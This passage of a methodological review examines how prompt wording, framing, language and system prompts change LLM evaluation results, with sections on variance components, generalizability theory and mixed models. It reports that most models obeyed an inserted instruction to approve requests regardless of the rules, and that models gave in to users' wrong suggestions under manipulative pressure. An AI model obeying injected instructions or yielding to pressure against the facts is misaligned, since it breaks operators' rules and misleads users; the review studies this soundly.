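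The experiment crossed the type of passage with three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles (eloquent and fragmentary) in nine scenarios from lending, university grade appeals and emergency medicine. Each model received each prompt 20 times. In 14,618 valid replies, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories did not have larger effects.

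Like Rauba and colleagues, Chun and Elkins tested changes that should alter the answer. In some prompts they changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700. The models gave the right new decision in 82% of these runs overall, and in at least 97% for four of the financial and medical scenarios. This makes simple rigidity an unlikely explanation, at least outside the grade appeals, where most of the failures occurred.

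The rules themselves said that personal stories were inadmissible, and the prompt put the story in a separate, labelled block. A second experiment crossed these two features in a 2 × 2 design with 10,473 valid replies:

| Rule against personal stories | Story in a separate block | Story among the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Present | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Removed | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

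Each cell is a difference between emotional and neutral prompts, so the gap between the two columns, 2.3 points on average, is an interaction. It estimates how much larger the story's effect is when the story is placed among the facts. Chun and Elkins treat any shift of less than 3 points as negligible and conclude that the models stayed robust in all four cells. But the confidence interval for the last cell runs from −1.1 to +5.8, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with one almost twice the 3-point limit.

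In five immigration scenarios, however, the emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points overall (0.4 to 1.1) but by 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B (3.2 to 8.7). In a small pilot with more persuasive stories, which another language model wrote, the average shift was only 0.6 points (−3.6 to +4.8). Yet 43% of the paired decisions in the pilot differed, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. Either the pilot matched its pairs differently, or the more persuasive stories changed many decisions in both directions and the changes cancelled out. The average shift is consistent with both explanations.

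### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed prompts in different ways. Chun and Elkins added irrelevant text and left the question alone, while Kostić and colleagues rewrote the question. The best evidence comes from comparisons within one experiment, where the models and tasks stay the same. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU nearly five times as much as changing the syntax did. In Chun and Elkins's scenarios, adding an emotional story had almost no effect, but seven of the eight models obeyed an inserted instruction to approve the request regardless of the rules, which raised approvals by 51 points. So a claim that a model is "robust to prompt changes" means little unless it lists the changes.

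The same data can also make a model look stable or fragile, depending on which response variable the analyst chooses. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' experiment, 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies were correct on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two wordings on this or any of the other five datasets. But the model gave the same answer in all 24 conditions for only 56% of the BoolQ questions. This measure gets stricter with every added condition, however, because a single different answer is enough for a question to fail.

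The measured effect of phrasing also depends on how answers are scored. When Hua and colleagues compared templates on SQuAD, using synonyms lowered the average exact-match score by 4.2 points but lowered a score based on similarity of meaning by only 1.8.

Task difficulty may be part of the explanation. When a model is close to undecided, a small change to the prompt can change its answer. Checking a credit score against a threshold is easy for a capable model, which may be why the emotional stories had so little effect. In three ambiguous scenarios, Chun and Elkins found a shift of 2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1). The largest shift, 8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9), came from a scenario that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress". These results fit the explanation but are too uncertain to confirm it.

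Difficulty alone cannot explain the insider-trading result. If two rates are 88.7 percentage points apart, the odds at the higher rate are at least about 280 times the odds at the lower one. (The ratio is smallest when the rates are symmetric around one half, at about 5.7% and 94.3%.) This is a large shift in log-odds whatever the model's starting point, so some of the variants evidently contained cues that strongly affected Llama 3.3's behaviour.

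These experiments provide little evidence that newer models are more robust. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini have almost the same accuracy on the original MMLU questions, but GPT-5 mini lost one point more with synonyms. GPT-5 nano lost 2.4 points more than GPT-4.1 nano. In Chun and Elkins's main experiment, the older and much smaller Llama 3 8B was as stable as GPT-5 mini. However, the strongest closed models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results may not hold for this year's flagship models.

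The experiments therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Models can ignore an irrelevant story when the rules are explicit but still lose accuracy when a question uses unusual words. It is less certain that they lose accuracy when users rephrase a question in ordinary ways, because the lexical study's largest effect comes from rewrites that sometimes damaged the question.

### Language

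Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, collected the scores of seven open-weight models on 15 multilingual benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine benchmarks test knowledge and understanding, and six test reasoning. Languages that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others. The median agreement across benchmarks was about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Average scores followed the amount of digital text and data available in each language. Uppadhyay and colleagues used a published classification with five tiers:

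| Resource tier | Knowledge and understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68% | 71% |

These averages make the comparison look more precise than it is, because the benchmarks cover different languages. One includes 62 languages and another only six, so a tier can look weak because its languages appear mainly in hard benchmarks. Some benchmarks also use different questions in each language. Uppadhyay and colleagues addressed the first problem by standardising scores within each benchmark. The order of the tiers stayed the same, and all ten pairwise differences between tiers were significant.

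They then fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the language model, the benchmark and the language. After accounting for the model and benchmark, the standard deviation between languages was 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. Features such as script, language family and grammatical distance from English explained 79% of this variation on understanding (90% credible interval 57% to 93%) and 92% on reasoning (73% to 99%).

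Explaining a score in this sense only means predicting it statistically. If only one language in the sample uses a certain script, a term for that script can account for that language's score whatever the real cause. The strongest single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. More training data in a language could raise both the similarity and the score, so the result does not show that making the representations more similar would improve scores.

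The effect of language depends partly on the model. Particular pairings of model and language did better or worse than the other terms predict, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points on understanding and 5.3 on reasoning. How finely a tokeniser splits a language's words had no clear effect on reasoning scores when averaged over the models, but the estimated effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A company that switches to another model therefore can't assume that the same languages will be weakest, even though the ranking of languages is mostly similar across models.

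DEPART measured accuracy on exam-like questions but did not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or includes a safety warning in every language. Accuracy may not predict these behaviours, since a model could know less in Swahili and still refuse as reliably as in English, or answer well in Swahili and leave out the warning. DEPART also did not vary the system prompt or the phrasing within a language, so its results cannot help a company choose a prompt that works better for Swahili speakers.

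### System prompts and pressure from the user

The factorial experiment on manipulative users, *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, crossed a truthful and an appeasing system prompt with four styles of pressure from the user. It tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Running every question in all 32 conditions takes nearly a million replies per model. The experiment measured whether the model chose the right option and, when the user suggested a wrong one, whether it gave in.

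The coefficients are in log-odds, with factor levels coded as −1 and +1, so switching on a factor with coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^(2β). For GPT-5, the appeasing prompt divided the odds of a correct answer by about 50 and multiplied the odds of giving in to the wrong suggestion by about 10. "Reality denial", in which the user forbids the model to mention facts that contradict them, divided the odds of a correct answer by 36 and multiplied the odds of giving in by 109. For example, if GPT-5 answered 95% of the questions correctly without reality denial (a hypothetical figure), it would answer about 34% correctly with it.

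Reality denial affected the open-weight Qwen3 models in the same direction, but much less. It cut Qwen3 8B's odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.8. By these figures, the most vulnerable of the six models was GPT-5, a closed model, although the paper says that open models are more vulnerable than closed ones.

Because the experiment crossed the system prompt with the user's style, it can show whether a company's prompt protects the model from a manipulative user. The next table gives the factor by which each style multiplies the odds, calculated from the published coefficients:

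| Model and response | Style of pressure | Truthful system prompt | Appeasing system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, correct answer | Conditional approval | × 0.82 | × 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B, correct answer | Reality denial | × 0.42 | × 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Max, gives in to wrong suggestion | Reality denial | × 5.1 | × 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives in to wrong suggestion | Reality denial | × 3.6 | × 0.42 |

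In the GPT-5 row, the user promises to trust the model and keep using it if it answers the way they prefer, and threatens to think it useless otherwise. This pressure cuts the odds of a correct answer by more than 80% under the appeasing prompt but has little effect under the truthful one. This is the kind of control-by-noise interaction that experimenters look for in robust design, and it favours the truthful prompt.

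The Gemini row shows why the main effect alone can mislead. Averaged over the two system prompts, reality denial had no significant effect on whether Gemini gave in. But it made Gemini more likely to give in under the truthful prompt and less likely under the appeasing one. A company that read only the main effect would wrongly conclude that reality denial doesn't make its truthful assistant more likely to give in. The truthful prompt is still the better choice for Gemini, since the appeasing one made it give in more often on average.

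The reality denial test fits the invariance requirement poorly because the user explicitly asks the model to answer as if their description of reality were correct, and then suggests a wrong option. A model that picks this option may be following an instruction to pretend rather than being misled about the facts. The same instruction would be harmless in a game or a piece of fiction. The other styles are cleaner tests, although the "directive control" text also asks for an answer "the way I want".

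Directive control more than doubled the odds of a correct answer for Gemini but cut them by more than half for Qwen3 8B. The paper suggests this difference may arise because firm instructions make some models follow the answer format more closely. The experiment used only one text for each style, so another firmly worded instruction might have a different effect. The design could also show whether two styles reinforce each other, but the published equation includes only the interactions between the system prompt and each style.

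### How the situation is described

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built the FRAGILE benchmark from 24,070 choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They changed the descriptions in three ways. "Value-tinted narration" describes the situation in terms that emphasise a value, such as care for others or free expression. "Temporal slice" stresses the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. "Narrative vividness" makes one option more concrete, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

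The main experiment applied one kind of framing at a time to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It also included ordinary paraphrases for comparison. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the share for paraphrases in brackets:

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
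| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid descriptions changed no more decisions than paraphrases did. Without that comparison, the 17.4% of Llama's decisions that changed would look like a sizeable effect of vividness. The short-term and long-term descriptions changed more decisions than paraphrases did, by 7 percentage points for Llama and Mistral and 18 for Qwen. Value-tinted narration had the largest effect, 15 to 26 points above the paraphrases.

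Many of the changes under paraphrase came from choices on which the model was almost evenly divided. Hwang and colleagues sampled each decision several times and called a shift large if the probability of an option moved by at least 15 percentage points. Paraphrasing the scenarios changed 18.0% of Llama's decisions, but only 3.9% changed with a large shift. The share that changed with a large shift was far higher for value-tinted narration, though the paper gives it as 30.5% in one table and 20.9% in another.

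Whether these effects are failures depends on whether the facts stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge these two posts differently. A language model rated the rewrites highly for preserving the facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's. But a description can leave out a relevant judgement without stating anything false. Hwang and colleagues also wrote the value-tinted versions to favour the option the model had not chosen. The flip rates therefore measure how easily a description can be written to push a model in a chosen direction, and users would usually push it less by accident.

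They then tried several ways to reduce the effect, which makes the experiment relevant to the choice of a system prompt. An instruction to evaluate the situation objectively instead increased the share of changed decisions across the three kinds of framing, from 28.6% to 50.7% for Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% for Qwen. Choosing between two options at random would change half of the decisions, so the models were about as consistent under this instruction as random choice.

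The paper's own method, VALIGN, combines a system prompt instructing the model to rely on its core values with two changes to the model's internal activations. One shifts the activations in a direction derived from those values, and the other removes directions associated with urgency and vividness. VALIGN lowered the share of changed decisions to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen.

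To find out which measures helped, Hwang and colleagues removed one at a time for Llama. Without the third measure, the temporal framing changed 45.6% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under the full method and 30.2% with no intervention. The other two measures together therefore made this problem worse, and helped only in combination with the third. A full factorial of the three measures would need eight combinations and could show which of the two was responsible. The second and third measures require access to the model's internals, so a company that uses the model through a provider's interface has only the system prompt as a control factor among the three.

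### Which interactions have these experiments measured?

Most of the interactions measured so far involve the context and the user's manner of asking:

| Experiment | Conditions it combined | Interactions it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* | Two system prompts and four user styles, fully crossed | Each user style with the system prompt |
| Chun and Elkins | Emotional or neutral text, the rule against stories, and the position of the text, fully crossed | Emotional text with the rule and with its position |
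| Hwang and colleagues | One framing at a time under several interventions | Framing with intervention |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Models, benchmarks and languages, with many combinations missing | Language with model and with benchmark |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Wording, worked examples, stray characters and temperature, fully crossed | None; they tested the average effect of each factor |
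| Kostić and colleagues | One change of wording at a time | None |

There is less evidence about conversation history. The eight-cell cancer-treatment experiment crosses it with query framing but does not separate a conversation's length from its escalation. The insider-trading test covers only one decision by an agent and does not cross the company's name with the other changes.

None of the six experiments in the table crosses language with phrasing or with the system prompt. They therefore cannot show whether slang does more harm in Portuguese than in English, as it did in the bleach example, or whether one system prompt reduces a gap between languages. The experiment on manipulative users comes closest, since its questions are in English and Chinese, but its equation has no term for language. Adding one would show whether pressure from the user works differently on the Chinese questions.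 Any difference could still come from the questions' content, because the two benchmarks contain different questions. To isolate the effect of language, the experimenters would have to translate the questions and the manipulative messages, and run both versions under both system prompts.

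## How much of the variation comes from each source?

An experiment that varies only the wording cannot show whether wording matters more than the choice of model, or whether either matters more than the luck of a single reply. To compare all three, an experimenter can cross several models with several prompts and run every combination repeatedly. The analyst then divides the total variance of the response into *variance components*, one for each source. (Transmitted variance is narrower, as it covers only what the noise factors cause at one control setting.)

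For run r of model m on prompt p, the equation is

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far model m's own average lies from it, and β_p is the same for prompt p. The interaction (αβ)_mp is the extra amount by which a particular prompt suits a particular model. The error ε_mpr is the difference between one reply and the long-run average for that model and prompt. If these terms are independent, their variances add up:

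σ²_total = σ²_m + σ²_p + σ²_mp + σ²_e

With one reply per cell, the analyst cannot separate the interaction variance from the error variance, because each cell's only reply includes both effects. With several replies per cell, the analyst can estimate the error variance, σ²_e, from the differences between replies within a cell. To estimate the interaction variance, the analyst can then subtract σ²_e/n, the sampling variance of an average of n replies, from the variation in cell averages that the main effects don't explain.

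In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked models for uses of a plastic bottle, and an automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. They collected 100 replies to each prompt from each model, which let them separate the effect of the prompt from the variation between replies to the same prompt. For the small model Mistral Nemo, the averages under ten prompts had a variance of about 0.010, while replies to the same prompt had a variance of about 0.015. Ten prompts with one reply each would therefore give scores with an expected variance of about 0.025. An experimenter who attributed all of it to the prompts would overstate the variance they cause by a factor of about 2.5.

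### Two experiments with very different shares

The full experiment crossed twelve models with the ten prompts, for 12,000 replies. Haase and colleagues analysed the originality of the ideas and their number:

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt (for number of ideas, the remainder) | 12.07% | 10.83% |
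| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompt seems to matter about as much as the model for originality and hardly at all for the number of ideas. It also hardly matters in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026). *EconEvals* asked six models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. It then repeated the test with an added sentence giving the user's name, using 36 different names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rate, and the name explained 0.31%, which was not significant. If names had no effect, they would explain about 0.36% by chance.

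The share of variation a factor explains depends on which levels the experimenter chose, so these results don't show that prompts matter a hundred times more for creativity than for financial choices. A name gives the model no reason to choose differently, but five of the ten bottle prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model to avoid generic ideas or that it was the most creative person on the planet. These prompts fail the invariance requirement, because a model that becomes more original in response is following instructions. The 36% therefore mostly measures how well instructions work rather than how fragile the models are.

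The other five prompts were the plain question and four minor variations, including one full of typing errors. Recalculating the components from the published cell averages for these five alone gives:

| Originality | All ten prompts | Plain question and minor variations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from prompts | 36% | about 10% |
| Share of variance from models | 41% | about 66% |
| Standard deviation between prompts | 0.17 points | 0.06 points |
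| Standard deviation between models | 0.18 points | 0.17 points |

The models' share of the variation rises from 41% to 66% because the prompts now differ less, while the models differ from one another about as much as before. Even the remaining 10% may overstate sensitivity to wording, because the two variations with the highest scores also put more emphasis on inventive or unusual ideas than the plain question did.

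The choice of models affects these shares in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro was so far ahead on originality that leaving it out would roughly halve the variance between models. In the main *EconEvals* experiment, its interest rate was 11.3%, while the other five models ranged from 3.8% to 6.8%. With six similar models, the other sources would have accounted for a larger share of the variation.

The two experiments also treated repeated runs differently. Fish and colleagues estimated each interest rate from choices at many sums of money, with 20 repetitions of each, so most of the random variation had averaged out before they calculated any shares. Haase and colleagues calculated shares from the scores of individual replies. If they had first averaged the 100 replies in each cell, the prompts' share of the variation in originality would have risen from 36% to 41% without any change in the models'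 behaviour.

A source can have a large effect even when its share of the variation is small. In Haase and colleagues' study, the "most creative person" prompt cut the average from 58 ideas to 20, and all twelve models produced fewer ideas with it than with the plain question, yet they call the effect of prompts on the number of ideas negligible. The prompts' share is only 4% because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas and no other model averaged more than 50, so differences between models account for most of the variation. Standard deviations in the units of the response are easier to compare across studies than shares, though they also depend on the levels chosen for each factor.

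*Beyond Benchmarks*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies factorial decomposition to the settings of the evaluation itself, such as the question format, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and how long an answer may be. The framework estimates the settings' main effects and interactions and generates new variants of the questions. The paper reports that these choices alone can shift accuracy by up to 70% and reverse the ranking of models. These results are a good reason to fix and report the settings, but the 70% is a maximum and depends on how extreme the tested levels were. For example, a length limit that cuts a model off before it reaches its answer will produce a score near zero, which is little evidence of how the model performs for users who impose no such limit.

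### Predicting how reliable another design would be

Variance components are more useful for planning the next experiment than for ranking causes. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, uses the components from one study to predict how reliable a different design would be. The analyst first chooses the *object of measurement*, the things the test should tell apart. The other conditions, such as prompts, questions or judges, are *facets*. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the AI system the object of measurement. It notes that earlier applications to language models chose the item instead, so they assessed the quality of the annotations rather than the benchmark.

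Like factors, facets can be fixed or random. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the individual writing tasks and the raters as random, and the two task types as fixed.

Suppose that an experimenter wants to rank models by originality, using n_p prompts and n_r runs of each. Every model receives the same prompts. The reliability is

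σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/n_p + σ²_e/(n_p·n_r))

This is the expected correlation between the models' scores in two such experiments with fresh prompts and fresh runs. The prompt component σ²_p does not appear, because a prompt that raises every model's score equally does not change the ranking. With Haase's shares for originality, one prompt and one run give

40.94 / (40.94 + 12.07 + 10.56) = 0.64

The formula gives these values for other designs:

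| Design | Replies per model | Reliability, originality | Reliability, number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| One prompt, 100 runs | 100 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Two prompts, one run each | 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Two replies to different prompts measure a model's originality slightly better than 100 replies to the same prompt. Repeating a prompt reduces only the error, not the interaction between model and prompt. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first of the twelve models with the "most creative person" prompt and eleventh with the prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking. Running either prompt more times would not have revealed its average position. *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the same reasoning to benchmarks that use AI judges. If a judge favours a particular system, adding questions does not remove the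 bias, but adding judges can.

Repeated runs are more useful for measuring the number of ideas, because that number varies more from reply to reply. For this measure, 100 runs of one prompt are better than one run each of two prompts, but one run each of ten prompts is better still and needs a tenth of the replies.

The result also depends on which prompts the experimenter wants to generalise to. With the variance components for the plain question and its minor variations, one prompt and 100 runs give a reliability of 0.92 for originality. A single prompt is therefore enough to rank these models if the only concern is small changes of wording, but not if users might give quite different instructions.

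Some decisions depend on the absolute score. A company that requires the chlorine warning in 95% of replies cares whether a prompt lowers the rate for every model, so the analyst has to add σ²_p/n_p to the denominator, which gives the *dependability coefficient*. For originality, this coefficient is 0.41 with one prompt and one run, and 0.87 with ten prompts and one run each.

A company that has already chosen its model and is comparing system prompts wants to know if a prompt works unusually well with that model, so the interaction between prompt and model counts as part of the differences it is trying to measure. For a model with typical variance components, one run per prompt gives a reliability of (36.43 + 12.07)/(36.43 + 12.07 + 10.56) = 0.82, and ten runs give 0.98. Repeated runs are the right remedy here because random variation between replies is the only source of error left in the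 formula.

### Model and prompt choice in judging lessons

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) apply the theory to a harder task, judging teaching quality from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They crossed 16 language models with three kinds of prompt: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra details from the scoring guide. Each model rated the lessons on several aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes.

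The response was the squared difference between the model's rating and a measure of how much that teacher's pupils had learned, with both on a standardised scale. Hardy and Kim wanted to know how much of the error a developer could remove by choosing another model or prompt. Their main estimates, as shares of the variance in squared error, were:

| Source | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
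| Model | 7% | 2% to 18% |
| Prompt | 2% | 0% to 58% |
| Aspect of teaching | 8% | 1% to 62% |
| Model × aspect × transcript | 19% | 5% to 23% |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 14% | 4% to 17% |
| Four-way interaction and residual error | 24% | 6% to 29% |

The paper concludes that model choice and prompting are weak ways to reduce error, and that together they reliably account for only 15% of it. The interactions partly support this conclusion. Changing the model or prompt does affect the error on particular transcripts, but a change that helps with one transcript can hurt with another, so it doesn't dependably reduce error.

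The 2% estimate for prompts is very uncertain, because its interval extends to 58%. Hardy and Kim interpret the long upper tail as a sign that prompting is brittle and can occasionally add large errors. A simpler explanation is that they had only three kinds of prompt, and similar results from three can't rule out a very different result from a fourth. The interval for the 16 models is far narrower.

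The task also limits what comparing models could have shown. On the four aspects that Hardy and Kim checked, even expert observers' ratings had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 with pupils' learning. If none of the tested models predicts an outcome well, swapping one for another will make little difference, but that does not show that a better model or prompt would also fail.

### Why three or four levels are too few to estimate a variance

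A variance component for prompts measures how much prompts in general differ, and each tested prompt supplies only one observation of that. If prompt effects follow a normal distribution and the experimenter measures k of them without error, the estimated variance divided by the true one follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by k − 1. This gives the following 95% intervals:

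| Number of levels | True variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 |

With three phrasings, the true variance could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to almost forty times the estimate. Only testing more phrasings narrows this range. Extra runs of the same phrasings do not help, because the range is calculated as if each phrasing's effect were already known exactly.

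*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes varying the phrasing of an AI judge's scoring instructions. In an earlier pilot, a judge had given exactly the same scores on a second run, which produced a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000 that would have been the same for a bad judge. The paper tests the proposal on 200 simulated studies, each with three phrasings, of a judge whose scores depend on the phrasing but never vary between runs. The estimates of the variance components were correct on average, but the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dependability coefficient were 0.667 and 0.988. Two experimenters studying the same judge could therefore reach very different conclusions, one that the phrasing hardly matters and the other that it is a serious problem.

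Published confidence intervals can leave out this uncertainty. Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.82% to 37.14% for the prompts' share of the variation in originality. They calculated it by resampling the replies within each cell while keeping the same ten prompts and twelve models, so it describes how precisely they measured those prompts, not how the share might change with ten others. Applying the multiples for ten levels to the prompt variance, and leaving the other components unchanged, gives a rough interval of 21% to 66%.

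The reliability of a ranking of models has a similar problem, because the variance between models is estimated from only twelve models. The true variance could be from half to nearly three times the estimate, so the reliability of 0.64 for one prompt and one run could be as low as 0.48 or as high as 0.84. For ten prompts with one run each, the range is only 0.90 to 0.98, so the advice to use several prompts still holds. The interaction component is also estimated more precisely, because it uses all 120 combinations of model and prompt.

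An experimenter who tests only three or four phrasings can treat phrasing as a fixed factor and report the result for each one. These separate results are more informative than an estimate of the variance between phrasings, which could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Mixed models and their assumptions

Most real experiments combine fixed and random factors, and a *mixed model* handles both in one equation. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* uses the example of several kinds of seed planted in several fields. The farmer wants to know how each kind of seed will perform in future, so seed is a fixed factor. Field is a random factor because the farmer isn't interested in these particular fields, but a sunny field still raises the yield of everything in it. The model gives each field its own random deviation from the average, which keeps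 a good field from making a seed look better than it is.

In the bleach example, language and system prompt take the place of the seeds, while the questions and their phrasings take the place of the fields. For a yes/no response, the equation is usually in log-odds:

log-odds of a warning = μ + system prompt + language + system prompt × language + u_question + v_phrasing

The first four terms are fixed. The terms u and v are random, and the analyst usually assumes that each is normally distributed with mean zero. Their fitted variances measure how much questions and phrasings differ. An analyst who left out u and v would be overconfident about the effects of language and prompt, because replies to the same question are not independent.

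*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) recommends models of this kind for AI benchmarks. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, the performance on all similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy treat the questions as fixed, while estimates of generalized accuracy treat them as random. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison includes uncertainty from the choice of questions.

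*New Report*, NIST's summary of tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, reports that the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to a simple average, but with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as that question effects follow a normal distribution. Suppose that an assistant nearly always gives the warning on 38 questions and never gives it on the other two. A normal distribution fits these questions badly, and the fitted spread would suggest that all 40 vary moderately. Plotting the estimated question effects can reveal the problem.

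The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. They answered each question more consistently when it was about data in small tables than when it was about whether an argument was valid, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. These patterns call for different remedies when an assistant omits a safety warning. If it always omits the warning on the same few questions, its developer can look for what those questions have in common. If it occasionally omits the warning on every question, asking again may produce it, but a user who does not know it is missing has no reason to ask again.

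*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits Bayesian versions of these models. The software follows the nested structure of many evaluations, in which repeated runs belong to questions, questions to topics, and topics to broader domains. The paper recommends it especially for expensive tests of AI agents, which may provide fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

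The main advantage with so little data is *partial pooling*, which pulls an estimate based on few runs towards the group average. In an invented example, warning rates average 80% and their true values have a standard deviation of 10 points between questions. For one question, the assistant gives the warning in only two of five runs. The sampling variance of the observed rate is about 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032 and the variance between questions is 0.01, so the question's own result gets a weight of

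0.01 / (0.01 + 0.032) = 0.24

The pooled estimate is 0.24 × 40% + 0.76 × 80%, or about 70%. If the assistant gave the warning in 20 of 50 runs, the weight on the 40% would rise to 0.76 and the estimate would fall to about 50%.

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, because many of the very low rates seen in five runs are due to chance. But it can hide a real failure. If the assistant usually omits the warning on one question, pooling makes its performance on that question look much better than it is, unless the question has been run many times. A tester looking for dangerous exceptions should therefore rerun the questions with the lowest raw rates before relying on the pooled rates.

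A Bayesian model also needs a *prior* for every unknown quantity, which is a probability distribution expressing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes assumptions explicit. They also say that the method can handle datasets of any size. It can produce an estimate from three phrasings, but so few contain little information about the variance between phrasings, so the prior largely determines how large that variance could be. An analyst can check this by refitting the model with a wider prior. If the upper limit for the phrasing variance changes a lot, it came from the prior rather than the experiment.

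## Do results for the tested phrasings hold for untested ones?

Suppose a company tests four phrasings of the bleach question 500 times each and finds the chlorine warning in 70% of the 2,000 replies. This is a very precise estimate of the warning rate for those four phrasings, but users will write thousands of others. An analyst who reports the margin of error for the four phrasings as the margin for the assistant's warning rate in general commits what psychologists call the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

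### Nouns, verbs and the fallacy

Herbert Clark described the fallacy in 1973 using a thought experiment from Coleman (1964), which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Two experimenters study how well people perform a task with words, such as spelling or typing them. Suppose people do equally well with nouns and verbs in general. The first experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that people do significantly better on the nouns. The second picks other nouns and verbs at random and finds the opposite. Either result could hold up with new participants and the same words, because the chosen nouns really were easier or harder than the chosen verbs, but neither is good evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

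Testing more people doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of words. If the average score varies between words with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the difference between the two sets' averages will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/20), or about 3 points. With enough participants, a 3-point difference that comes only from the choice of words becomes highly significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often the usual tests find an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended one, for example 50% instead of 5%.

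The same problem occurs in brain imaging. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) point out that researchers show people a sample of faces or words but don't allow for differences between those items when analysing the results. Strictly speaking, the conclusions then apply only to the items in the study. Yarkoni later argued, in a 2022 paper that Ball and colleagues cite, that this kind of mistake extends far beyond language and explains many failed replications in the social sciences.

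There are good objections to applying this argument everywhere. An experiment always leaves some conditions unvaried, such as the colour of the experimenter's socks, and if each of them counted as a random factor, no experiment could support a general claim. Tests that allow for variation between items can also miss real effects, since Forster and Dickinson found them very conservative when items differ little. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* describes a similar dispute among social psychologists during an earlier crisis of confidence in their field. Epstein doubted that even a replicable result would hold across minor changes in the stimuli. Gergen argued that psychological findings do not stay stable over time, and Schlenker accused him of "undue pessimism".

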